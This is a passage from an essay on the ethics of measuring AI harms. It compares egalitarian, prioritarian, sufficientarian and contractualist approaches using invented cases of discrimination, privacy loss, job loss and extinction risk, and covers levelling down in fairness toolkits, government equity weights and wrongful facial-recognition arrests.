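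Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people have an interest in their social standing. If they do, a model that lowers a group's standing harms its members directly, even if none of them loses money or feels upset. That seems right when the effect is real, since most people don't want to live among neighbours who look down on them. When an output changes nobody's opinion of the group, it is clearer to call it a wrong, or a bad output, than a harm.

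### Why courts and cost-benefit tables miss it

A US federal court would probably dismiss most complaints about stereotypes. A story in which every doctor is a man names nobody, and millions of women would share any injury it caused. Even Chien and Danks's loan applicant, whom the algorithm labeled individually, might lose, because a label that stays in the lender's files resembles the unsent credit reports in *TransUnion*. European law is more open to the applicant, who could claim compensation for distress if the lender had breached the GDPR.

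An economist can include representational harm by asking people what they would pay to avoid it, as with the $5 in case B. But the harm itself can reduce that amount. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that people who keep seeing men in high-status jobs may come to regard fewer careers as possible for themselves. A girl who has stopped imagining herself as an engineer might pay nothing to remove the stereotype that put her off. Her lower lifetime earnings would still be a loss, but no economist could trace them to particular stories.

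In case A, the cost-benefit table therefore covers only the 10,000 people who lost income. If the hiring system rated everyone in the group as less able, it may also have demeaned the applicants it correctly rejected and people who never applied.

### What the distinction leaves out

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), Shelby, Rismani and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, found that two categories were not enough, and added three more: quality-of-service harms, where a system works less well for some groups; interpersonal harms, such as harassment; and harms to society, such as damage to public information. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found an example of a quality-of-service harm: language models perform worse on text in dialect than on text with random noise added.

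Allocative and representational harm, as fairness researchers usually define them, both involve a comparison between groups. Applied to the four cases, they give these results:

| Case | Allocative harm? | Representational harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Discrimination | Yes | Yes, if the system portrays the group as less able |
| B. Privacy loss | Only if someone uses the profiles to deny a group something | Possibly, if the system assigns people identities they did not choose |
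| C. Job loss | Only if the losses fall unfairly on a social group | No |
| D. Extinction risk | No | No |

The workers in case C lose a lot, but an employer can automate a job without thinking less of the people who do it. Engelmann and Susser make a similar point about layoffs caused by market pressure, and they use it to argue against treating every injustice as a failure of respect.

Case D doesn't count as a harm here because extinction would leave no group worse off than another. Adding more categories of harm doesn't necessarily change that. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts harms into nine main categories and 69 subcategories, but it deliberately covers only near-term and documented harms, which excludes extinction. If the danger in case D threatened only one ethnic group, fairness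 researchers could call it an extreme allocative harm. Extending the same danger to everyone would remove the inequality but increase the expected number of deaths.

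## Does it matter how badly off the victims already are?

A comparison between two groups shows how far apart they are, but not whether the worse-off group is destitute or merely less rich. Many people who hold the distributive conception care about how badly off that group is at least as much as they care about the gap. Philosophers disagree about why distribution matters. Egalitarians object to inequality itself, prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough.

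### Equality, priority and sufficiency

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the British philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a parent choosing whether to move to the city or the suburbs with two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The disabled child could get special treatment in the city, while the healthy child would flourish in the suburbs. In Parfit's figures, the city would leave the healthy child with 20 units of wellbeing and the disabled child with 10, while the suburbs would leave them with 25 and 9. The total is larger in the suburbs, 34 against 30, so a parent who cared only about the total would move there.

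An egalitarian has a reason to choose the city, because the gap between the children is 10 units there and 16 in the suburbs. Parfit states the egalitarian principle as "It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others". Most egalitarians also want people to be better off, and they have no formula for weighing that aim against equality.

Prioritarians think that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". They might also favour the city, but because the disabled child is badly off, not because of the gap between the children. One more unit for the disabled child could matter more than five for the healthy one, and it would matter just as much if the disabled child had no sibling. Parfit compares this with altitude. People high on a mountain struggle to breathe because the air is thin, and they would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them.

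Prioritarians can disagree about how much more the worse off should count, and therefore about where the family should live. The legal scholar Matthew Adler recommends putting each person's wellbeing through a function that rises more and more slowly, then adding up the results. If the parent adds square roots, the suburbs still score higher, by 8.0 to 7.6. If the parent uses minus one divided by wellbeing, which favours the worse off more strongly, the city scores slightly higher (−0.150 against −0.151).

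The best-known sufficientarian is the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1987 that if everyone had enough, it would be "of no moral consequence" whether some had more. If 10 units are enough, only the city gives both children enough. If 9 are enough, both children have enough wherever they live, and the parent may as well choose the place with the larger total. Frankfurt took "enough" to mean reasonable contentment, which can differ from person to person, as *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains.

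All three principles require a way to tell who is badly off. Parfit distinguishes between people whose lives as a whole go worse, people who are worse off now, and people with the most urgent needs. This is why it was unclear how the distributive conception applied to Zhou, the Hangzhou worker, whose past income was high but whose prospects were poor.

### The levelling-down objection

If inequality is bad in itself, getting rid of it must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Parfit gives the example of a world in which some people are blind. Blinding everyone else would make people equal in this respect but help nobody. Egalitarians would still seem to have to accept that it was good in one way. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.

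Some egalitarians, including Larry Temkin, think that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Temkin doesn't want to blind anybody, because he thinks equality is not all that matters. Parfit (2012) replied that this isn't good enough, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts count in favour of an outcome, and the blindness of people who could have seen doesn't seem to count in favour of anything.

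Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see no gain in a change that benefits nobody. They can also explain most of what makes equality attractive. Parfit imagines two populations separated by an ocean that nobody has crossed, and compares a world where half the people have 100 units of welfare and half have 200 with one where everyone has 140. Many people prefer the equal world even though its average is lower. Envy and conflict can't explain this preference, since neither population knows that the other exists. An egalitarian would explain it by the inequality itself, while a prioritarian can say that raising half the people from 100 to 140 matters more than lowering the other half from 200 to 140.

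Egalitarians can also reply by treating inequality as an injustice that somebody commits rather than as a bad state of affairs. They can then object when an employer pays equally good workers unequally, without wishing misfortune on the better paid. But this view is close to the rights-based conception and shares its difficulty with losses that nobody wrongfully causes. If lawful automation ruins one region and enriches another, egalitarians who take this view may have no grounds to object.

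### Fairness methods that make people worse off

Levelling down is a practical problem in machine learning. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods often make systems fair by treating one group worse. Developers usually measure unfairness as a gap between groups, such as a difference in error rates, and look for the most accurate system with little or no gap.

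Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose that 1,000 people in each group will develop the disease, and that the system catches 700 of the Black patients and 900 of the white patients. Its developer can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, so that the system flags those it had narrowly classified as low risk. It then catches 800 of the 1,000 Black patients who will develop cancer, but also causes some unnecessary scans. Lowering the threshold further would produce more false alarms than the hospital can handle.

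The system still catches 100 more cancers in white patients than in Black patients. The developer can close this gap by no longer flagging white patients who barely qualify as high risk, until the system catches 800 cancers in each group. The groups are then equal, but 100 more people have undetected cancer and no Black patient is better off.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A system's predictions about borderline patients are its least certain, so changing them reduces accuracy only slightly. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means changing borderline predictions in both groups, upwards for one and downwards for the other. Closing it by raising only the worse-served group would mean overriding more certain predictions. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for systems with accurate confidence scores, changing predictions in both groups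 achieves equality with the smallest loss of accuracy.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets about income and credit. In each test they report, the gap shrank partly because the disadvantaged group did better and partly because the advantaged group did worse. They cite a more worrying result from image recognition research, where most of the methods tested narrowed the gap by catching fewer true cases in every group. Developers can easily overlook this because fairness reports tend to give only the size of the gap. In the cancer example, such a report would show the gap falling from 20 points to zero but leave out the 100 missed cancers.

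A few tests on standard datasets have found levelling down, but they don't show how often it happens in hospitals or banks. The objection to it is strongest where the system provides something that everyone could have, such as a correct cancer diagnosis. Missing a white patient's tumour doesn't help anyone else get diagnosed, unless follow-up scans are scarce. But if an employer has 100 jobs to fill, hiring fewer men leaves room for more women.

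Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require the system to catch at least 85% of cancers in every group. The hospital would then have to find another 50 cases among the Black patients, perhaps by paying for more scans or collecting better data, and would have no reason to miss any among the white patients. This approach is close to sufficientarianism and requires somebody to choose the minimum.

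### Ranking cases A to C again

If harm is counted in dollars, the privacy loss (case B) is worse than the discrimination (case A), and the job loss (case C) is no harm at all. A more realistic analyst would take into account that $1,000 makes more difference to a poor person than to a rich one.

A common way to do this is to measure wellbeing by the natural logarithm of income, so that halving anyone's income costs them 0.693 units. The three cases then come out as follows, counting one year's losses and treating the $5 in case B as lost income:

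- In case A, 10,000 people lose 0.693 units each, or 6,931 in all.
- In case B, 50 million people lose 0.0001 units each, or 5,000 in all.
- In case C, 200,000 workers lose 0.693 units each, or 138,629 in all. The other 100 million people gain about 0.0012 units each, or 119,928 in all, which leaves a net loss of about 18,700.

Discrimination and privacy loss have swapped places, and job loss has moved from the bottom of the list to the top. Job loss still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the winners could afford to compensate the workers, but if they don't, total wellbeing falls.

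Modest changes to the numbers would undo these reversals. If each person in case B had valued their privacy at $7 instead of $5, privacy loss would still outrank discrimination. If automation had made each of the winners in case C $70 better off instead of $60, automation would count as a net gain.

The logarithm reflects only the fact that an extra dollar adds less wellbeing when a person has more money, which even an analyst who wants only to maximize total wellbeing would take into account. On this scale, a rejected applicant who falls from $20,000 to $10,000 loses as much wellbeing as a displaced worker who falls from $40,000 to $20,000, so the aggregate-welfare conception treats their losses as equal. A prioritarian gives the applicant's loss more weight because the applicant was worse off to begin with. On this view, wellbeing itself has what Parfit calls "diminishing marginal moral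 importance", much as money has diminishing value.

A stronger function, minus one divided by income, gives the applicant's loss twice the weight of the worker's. The total losses are then about 2.6 for case C, 0.5 for case A and 0.1 for case B, in units that are only useful for comparison. The order is the same as with the logarithm, but it is much harder to overturn. The privacy loss would have to be worth about $25 a person to equal the loss from discrimination, and the winners in case C would have to gain more than $125 each to outweigh the workers' losses.

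Two analysts can use the same function for different reasons. One may think that the value of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, which is what economists mean when they set γ at 2. The other may think that wellbeing grows logarithmically with money and that the worse off also deserve priority. Both would rank the cases identically, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether an analyst is a prioritarian.

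### Where is the line for "enough"?

A sufficientarian analyst needs a threshold, so suppose that people in the invented country need $25,000 a year. The simplest measure is the number of people each harm pushes below that line. Job loss pushes 200,000 people below it, and discrimination pushes nobody, because the applicants were already below it. This measure therefore counts no harm from discrimination, even though discrimination halves the income of some of the poorest people in the country.

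Measuring how far people fall below the line avoids that absurd result. Each displaced worker ends up $5,000 short, for a combined shortfall of $1 billion. Each rejected applicant goes from $5,000 short to $15,000 short, which increases their combined shortfall by $100 million. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Measure | A. Discrimination | B. Privacy loss | C. Job loss |
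|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $100 million lost | $250 million lost | $2 billion gained |
| Logarithm of income | 6,931 lost | 5,000 lost | 18,700 lost |
| Minus one over income | 0.5 lost | 0.1 lost | 2.6 lost |
| People newly below $25,000 | None | None | 200,000 |
| Added shortfall below $25,000 | $100 million | None | $1 billion |

Privacy loss doesn't count on either threshold measure, since people on $49,995 still have enough, and neither do the gains in case C. A sufficientarian who looks only at the shortfall would condemn the automation even if it made each of the 100 million winners $10,000 richer. To avoid this, some sufficientarians use other aims, such as raising total wellbeing, to decide between outcomes in which equally many people have enough. That wouldn't help in case C, because 200,000 people no longer have enough.

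The obvious objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If the line were $19,000 instead of $25,000, the displaced workers would all stay above it, the applicants would all fall below it, and the ranking would reverse. If it were exactly $50,000, case B would push 50 million people below the line by $5 each. *Why not More Equality?* raises the related question of why justice should demand nothing more once everyone has enough, when some remaining inequalities have no justification.

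Sufficientarians can reply that a line need not be exact to be useful. There is a real difference between a family that can pay the rent and one that can't, even if no particular dollar separates them. That justifies special concern for people far below any plausible line, but not treating incomes of $24,900 and $25,100 very differently. A prioritarian can show the same concern for the poorest without a line, although deciding how much more weight to give benefits to worse-off people also takes judgement.

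### Equity weights in government

British officials can use equity weights, which they call welfare weights or distributional weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to appraising policies, gives this formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. They then multiply each group's gains and losses by its weight and must show the weighted result beside the unweighted one. If a policy aims to redistribute, or would have very large distributional effects, they should estimate how it affects each group's welfare. If these effects are minor, a brief description is enough.

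The median income in the invented country is $50,000. If each person is a household of one, the rejected applicants have a weight of 3.29, which raises their $100 million loss from discrimination to $329 million, more than the $250 million privacy loss. The displaced workers have a weight of 1.34. Their weighted loss is about $5.3 billion, less than the winners' $6 billion gain, so case C is still a net gain.

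That last result uses a fixed weight of 1.34, which is right for someone on $40,000, but these workers fall to $20,000, where the weight should be 3.29. If the weight rises as their income falls, their weighted loss is $8.2 billion and the automation does about $2.2 billion of net harm. A fixed weight works for small changes in income, such as a higher bus fare, but understates the loss of half a salary.

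HM Treasury describes the exponent, 1.3, as an estimate of how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Its method for discounting the future depends on much the same idea but uses 1. In their independent report for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 1.25 for both. They call the exponent in the weights "inequality aversion", which sounds more like a moral preference than a fact about money. Using 1.25 would lower the applicants' weight only slightly, from 3.29 to 3.14.

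Analysts also have to work out who ends up with the benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits pass from one market into another. For example, a faster train to a poor district may push up rents there, so landlords end up with part of the passengers' gain. An analyst who weighted the whole benefit as if it went to poor people would overstate its value.

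In 2023 the Biden administration allowed US federal agencies to use equity weights when analyzing regulations. It did so in a new version of Circular A-4, the guide to regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025), OMB rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the one from 2003. Under the 2003 version, agencies describe how costs and benefits fall on different groups, but the main calculation counts every dollar equally.

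The weights had critics before the change of government. OMB had asked nine experts to review the draft, and *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that they mostly thought the draft's changes to distributional analysis were unwise. The economist Glenn Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, wants the main estimates to use ordinary market values, with separate figures showing which groups gain and which lose. This is close to British practice, since a minister who receives both sets of figures can ignore the weighted ones.

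### Why many economists prefer taxes

Many economists who want to help the poor still oppose equity weights, because they think taxes and benefits help them at a lower cost. With a weight of 3.29, a regulation passes even if it costs people on average incomes $3 for every $1 it gives to the rejected applicants. Suppose the government could instead deliver $1 to the applicants by taxing those same people $1.30, with 30 cents lost to administration and weaker incentives to work. If it dropped the regulation and sent the applicants $2 for every $1 the regulation would have given them, the taxpayers would pay $2.60 instead of $3, and both groups would be better off.

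Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a more general version of this argument in 1994. A legal rule that favours people with low incomes discourages work much as a tax does, because people lose the advantage as they earn more. Favouring them also makes the rule itself less efficient. On this argument, regulators should choose the most efficient rule and leave redistribution to the tax system. Officials who apply weights may also be overriding elected politicians' decisions about how much to redistribute.

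The argument is persuasive for small losses of money, but less so for the harms in the cancer example and case A. Money can't detect a tumour, give a rejected applicant the job or undo the insult. Income taxes are also an imprecise way to compensate people for a particular loss. A displaced worker on $20,000 would get the same help as someone who had always earned $20,000, even though the displaced worker has a mortgage based on a former salary of $40,000.

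It also matters whether the transfer takes place. If the winners in case C compensate the workers in full, there is no harm by any measure in the table. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the automation usually can't change the tax code. If an analyst leaves out the weights because taxes could compensate the workers, but nobody expects the legislature to pass such a tax, the analyst will report a $2 billion gain even though 200,000 people will be living on half their former income.

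## Can small harms to many people outweigh a grave harm to one?

Equity weights make a poor person's loss count for more, but analysts still add it to everyone else's gains and losses. However much the displaced workers' losses count in case C, gains of a few dollars each will outweigh them if enough people receive them. Some philosophers reject adding gains and losses across people. They think a $60 gain can't justify halving someone else's income, even if 100 million people each gain that much.

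### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagines that he owns some life-saving medicine. One patient needs all of it, and five others need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six patients an even chance, and he would do the same if there were 50 people instead of five.

Taurek begins with the one patient, whom he calls David. If David owned the medicine, he would do nothing wrong by taking it. If someone told him that five deaths are worse than one, David could reply, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, just as he would, and nobody would lose five. In the same way, many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". Taurek would add up the value of objects if he had to rescue them from a fire, but he cares about people's losses because of what each loss means to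 the person who suffers it.

Taurek's argument depends on the claim that a bystander may do for David whatever David may do for himself. Most people think they may keep their own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. On Taurek's reasoning, a bystander may then save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, an awkward consequence that he accepts. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the step from the arm's owner to the bystander. People may give their own limbs special weight, but a bystander who cares equally about both strangers has no such excuse. Parfit also thinks that giving everyone equal weight is a reason to save more people, since each extra person counts as much as the first. That seems right, because five deaths are worse than one even though no single person suffers more than one death.

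### Comparing complaints one by one

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a more systematic alternative to adding up harms, called contractualism. On this view, an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people can object only on their own behalf. If one principle makes somebody lose an hour and every alternative makes somebody else lose a leg, the person who loses the hour can't reasonably object. Nor can a million people who each lose an hour, because they can't combine their complaints.

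In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injury won't get worse if they wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching.

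In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubts that most people share Scanlon's intuition. One reader of his blog post suggested that the example mixes two issues, because Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit. The reader also thought that people have poor intuitions about large numbers. Giving each viewer a slight headache instead of a missed match easily fixes the first problem. The second is more serious because nobody can picture a billion headaches.

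Contractualism has more trouble when the harms are alike. In Taurek's case, David and each of the five stand to lose their lives. If none of the five can appeal to the other four's losses, the complaints are equal and contractualism seems to recommend a coin toss. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon tried to avoid this by treating the extra people as tie-breakers. One person on each side balances the other, and anyone left over on the larger side could complain that a coin toss ignores them. The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected that this complaint tacitly relies on the numbers, because no single member of the larger group has a stronger reason than David.

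Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now thinks his strict one-against-one comparison was a mistake. A principle must account for everyone's reasons, so David must consider all five people's reasons for wanting to live. Those reasons can add up, just as a father may go home early because his wife wants help and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice, though neither reason alone would be enough. David's reason to reject a principle of saving the five balances one of theirs, and the other four remain. But Scanlon has no general account of how reasons of different strengths add up, so the revision helps with five deaths against one but leaves many other cases open.

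In one of Parfit's later examples, a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless a doctor intervenes. The doctor can either let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years if the doctor helped everyone, and each of the others would lose five if he helped only Blue. A strict comparison of individual complaints favours Blue, even though the others would lose five million years between them. Parfit thought this was clearly the wrong answer.

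### Adding only comparable harms

A compromise is to add up harms only when they are close enough in size. *Aggregation and two moral methods* (Kamm, 2005) examines when claims balance each other and when an extra claim may break a tie. In one example, a rescuer can either save one person's life or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat. It seems wrong to let the sore throat decide who lives, although the chance to save an extra life could decide it.

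Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns this idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets it out step by step:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would benefit the person, and the worse off the person would be without it.
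4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Under this rule, saving many people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one person from death, but preventing very minor harms cannot, however many people they affect. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides which claims are relevant by considering whether an outsider could sympathise with someone who put their own claim first. Many people could sympathise with a man who refused to lose both legs to save a stranger's life, but few could if he refused to put up with a headache.

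The rule can produce circular choices. Suppose a leg is relevant to a life and a finger is relevant to a leg, but a finger is not relevant to a life. Saving 1,000 people's legs then beats saving one life, and saving ten million people's fingers beats saving 1,000 legs. But saving one life beats saving ten million fingers. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems that such cycles create.

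Tomlin argues that the rule also breaks basic requirements of consistency. A rescuer who follows it would save the ten million fingers rather than the 1,000 legs. If one dying person is added to each side, the fingers no longer count, because they compete with a life, but the legs still count. The rescuer therefore switches to the legs, although both sides have gained the same thing. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends limited aggregation against this charge.

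These inconsistencies are a problem, but the alternatives have problems too. Someone who always adds up people's harms must leave Jones in pain if enough people are watching. Refusing ever to add them up means giving Blue her 40 years.

### Identified and statistical victims

Governments could prevent some road deaths by lowering speed limits, but they often don't, partly because millions of drivers would lose a few minutes. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues from such examples that nearly everyone already lets small conveniences outweigh deaths. A contractualist can reply that each driver accepts a tiny risk of death in exchange for a lifetime of faster journeys, so the speed limit doesn't sacrifice a particular person to save other people a few minutes.

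This reply judges complaints ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends that approach with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated with one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp.
- Vaccine 2 leaves 999,000 children perfectly healthy but does nothing for the other 1,000, and doctors know who they are.
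- Vaccine 3 gives every child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death.

Vaccines 2 and 3 would each lead to about 1,000 deaths. But the 1,000 children whom vaccine 2 can't protect are identified victims, and each can object that dying is far worse than limping. Vaccine 3's victims are only statistical, since some children will almost certainly die but nobody can tell which. Choosing it over vaccine 1 replaces each child's certain limp with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and many parents would accept that on their child's behalf. Frick therefore thinks doctors may choose vaccine 3 over vaccine 1, but not vaccine 2.

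Other contractualists judge complaints ex post, by what each person ends up suffering. About 1,000 children will die after receiving vaccine 3, and each of those deaths is worse than a limp, so vaccine 3 is as wrong as vaccine 2. This view protects people whether or not anyone can name them, but taken strictly it would also forbid air travel, since planes sometimes crash into people on the ground. To avoid this result, Otsuka discounts each ex post complaint by the probability that anyone will suffer the harm.

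The ex ante approach also has problems. Suppose the 1,000 children who would die are already on a list in a sealed envelope. Under this approach, the vaccine is acceptable while the envelope stays closed but wrong once someone opens it, although the same children would die either way. The approach also seems to let a government pick people by lottery for lethal medical experiments, as long as the program improved everyone's chances of survival before the draw. To avoid this, Frick requires a policy to be justifiable to each person at every stage. The lottery fails this test once it has picked a victim, because that person can object to being experimented on.

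### A wrongful arrest

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* recounts that a sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance photos through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photo out of a lineup. Dillon has sued the police. Others have lost more, including a woman named Williams who spent six months in jail after a false match in Maryland, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*.

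Suppose a face recognition network saves ten million people one minute each at ticket gates every year, but also leads the police to jail one innocent person for six months. The saved minutes add up to 19 years, about 38 times as long as the jail term. A minute in jail is far worse than a minute in a queue, but whatever weight an economist gives the jail term, the time saved by a large enough crowd would outweigh it. If we compare individual complaints instead, the jail term matters more, because without the network nobody in the queue would lose more than a minute a year. Voorhoeve's rule gives the same result, because a lost minute is too minor to be relevant when compared with six months in jail.

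Judged ex ante, the network looks acceptable again. If everyone is equally likely to be the victim, each person's one-in-ten-million chance of six months in jail averages out to less than two seconds in jail. Even if a minute in jail is 20 times as bad as a minute in a queue, each person gains more than they risk. But face recognition makes more mistakes with some people than with others. If the victim always came from a group of 100,000 people whom the software recognises badly, each of them would face an average of 2.6 minutes in jail in exchange for saving one minute at the gates. They could reasonably object even before anyone knew which of them the police would arrest.

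Frick's requirement about stages also applies to police use of facial recognition. Everyone might accept a policy of searching for suspects by face, but once the software matches a man to a suspect, he is an identified victim if the police get it wrong. He can demand that they check where he was at the time of the crime before they arrest him. Common Dreams reports the case of Jalil Richardson, who says he spent more than 50 days in jail over a stolen vehicle before prosecutors dropped the charges. It quotes the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office as calling the software "just one tool in a large toolbox". Richardson's time sheets showed that he had been at work in North Carolina, and checking them first would have placed almost no burden on everyone else.

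The comparison is harder when the police use the software to find a child's kidnapper rather than to shorten queues. The child has a complaint at least as serious as the wrongly jailed person's, and a contractualist could accept some risk of error to help the child.

### The largest complaint in each case

To rank the four cases this way, an analyst finds the person with the most to lose in each and ignores how many others are affected. Losing half one's income lowers welfare by 0.69 units on the logarithmic income scale. A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million is 200 times an income of $50,000, so a death is a loss of about 200 units and a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is a loss of 0.2.

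| Case | Largest complaint ex ante | Largest complaint ex post, if the catastrophe occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A. Discrimination | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B. Privacy loss | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| C. Job loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| D. Extinction risk | 0.2 | 200 |

Extinction risk is the largest harm in dollars but ranks below discrimination and job loss here, because this ranking ignores population size. Privacy loss ranks last because each of the 50 million people affected has a complaint of only 0.0001, and their complaints aren't added together. Job loss counts as a serious harm even though the country gains $2 billion, because each person who benefits gains only 0.0012 units. Discrimination and job loss tie, but Voorhoeve's rule would break the tie in favour of the rejected applicants, who were poorer to begin with.

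Ex post, extinction moves to the top if it happens and to the bottom if it doesn't, which is little help to anyone who has to decide beforehand. Otsuka's discount solves this by multiplying the 200 units by 1 in 1,000, but that brings the complaint back to 0.2.

Where extinction ranks ex ante depends on its probability. It would rank first if the risk were above about 1 in 290, and many AI researchers think it is. But the table counts only one year of lost income, and a rejected applicant who never recovered would have a much larger complaint.

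The ex ante column also treats the cases unequally, because it measures discrimination after the system has rejected people but extinction before anyone knows whether it will happen. If nobody can tell which of 50,000 rejected applicants are the 10,000 victims, each has only a fifth of the full complaint, or 0.14, which is less than the 0.2 for extinction. As with the sealed envelope, learning the victims' names changes the ranking without changing what happens to anybody.

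### Should contractualists pay for AI safety?

The complaint of 0.2 is about the whole risk, but a donor can usually remove only a small part of it. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that people who are sceptical about adding up claims should therefore reject much of the spending longtermists recommend. In her main example, Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal catastrophe. The research would halve that risk and so save 50 lives on average, five times as many as the treatment.

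Ex ante, each patient can avoid almost certain death, while each member of the public can avoid only a 1 in 2 million chance of it. On the logarithmic scale, the patients' complaints are worth almost 200 units each and the public's 0.0001, the same as the privacy loss in case B. Curran thinks the smaller complaints are irrelevant, because a tiny risk of death doesn't entitle someone to let another person die. If a child were choking across a road, for example, a bystander would have to cross and help, despite a very small risk of being killed by a car.

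The ex post approach would favour the research if each person's risk were independent, because about 50 fewer people would then die. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone or nobody, so Arthur can be almost certain that his donation will save no one. He therefore can't justify the patients' deaths by pointing to 50 others he expects to save. Curran discounts each of the 100 million complaints by 99.99995%, which makes them as weak as they were ex ante.

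Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* uses the ex ante approach and reaches a similar conclusion. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) is a charity that provides bed nets. Most children who sleep under a net would have survived without one, so the children are statistical victims too, but a net lowers a child's risk far more than Arthur's research would.

One objection is that the danger from AI may be much greater than one in a million. Curran replies that the strength of a complaint depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, and people have little control over the far future. This reply works against a donor who hopes to help people thousands of years from now, but it is weaker against large programmes that protect people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's package, mostly about pandemics, would lower each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. A bystander is much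 less clearly required to run a risk of that size to save a stranger.

Another objection is that Curran discounts the complaints for probability too early. She could first compare one death with another, find them equally serious, add up all 100 million, and only then multiply by the probability. This method would favor the research. But it would also forbid a new flight path that saved huge numbers of passengers time and carried a minute risk of killing one islander. The islander's possible death would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant before anyone considered how unlikely that death was.

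A third reply is to accept the reasoning and conclude that limited aggregation must be wrong. Curran admits that her argument would also count against many ordinary precautions against natural disasters. It also has the odd result that Arthur may fund the research if it would prevent 50 scattered deaths, but not if it gives the same people the same protection against dying together. Curran wants a theory that lets people guard against catastrophes without letting the many override the few in cases like Jones's, but she suspects that no consistent theory does both.

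Her argument is about whom a donor should help, so it doesn't show that anyone may create the danger. Arthur doesn't expose anybody to a catastrophe by treating the ten patients. A developer who builds the system in case D gives each of 100 million people a complaint of 0.2 units. To justify that to them, the developer would need to find somebody who would lose at least as much if nobody built it.

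## Is algorithmic discrimination inefficient, unfair or a violation of rights?

The hiring system in case A rejects 10,000 people who should have got the jobs, and nobody gains, so an economist, a fairness researcher and a lawyer can all object to it. They are more likely to disagree about a system that makes few mistakes but still selects far fewer people from one group than from another.

### Prejudice and statistics

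The economist Gary Becker gave the first formal account of discrimination in 1957. He treated prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. Suppose a worker would produce $50,000 a year, and an employer dislikes hiring from the worker's ethnic group as much as losing $5,000. The employer will pay the worker at most $45,000. An unprejudiced competitor could offer $46,000 and still make $4,000. Competition should therefore gradually drive prejudiced employers out of business. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that discrimination had survived many decades of competition. Prejudiced customers may be part of the explanation, because an employer who depends on them can lose money by hiring fairly.

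Becker's theory is awkward for the aggregate-welfare conception because the employer's satisfaction at excluding people might count as a gain. Some welfare economists leave such preferences out of the sum, but they need a moral reason to do so.

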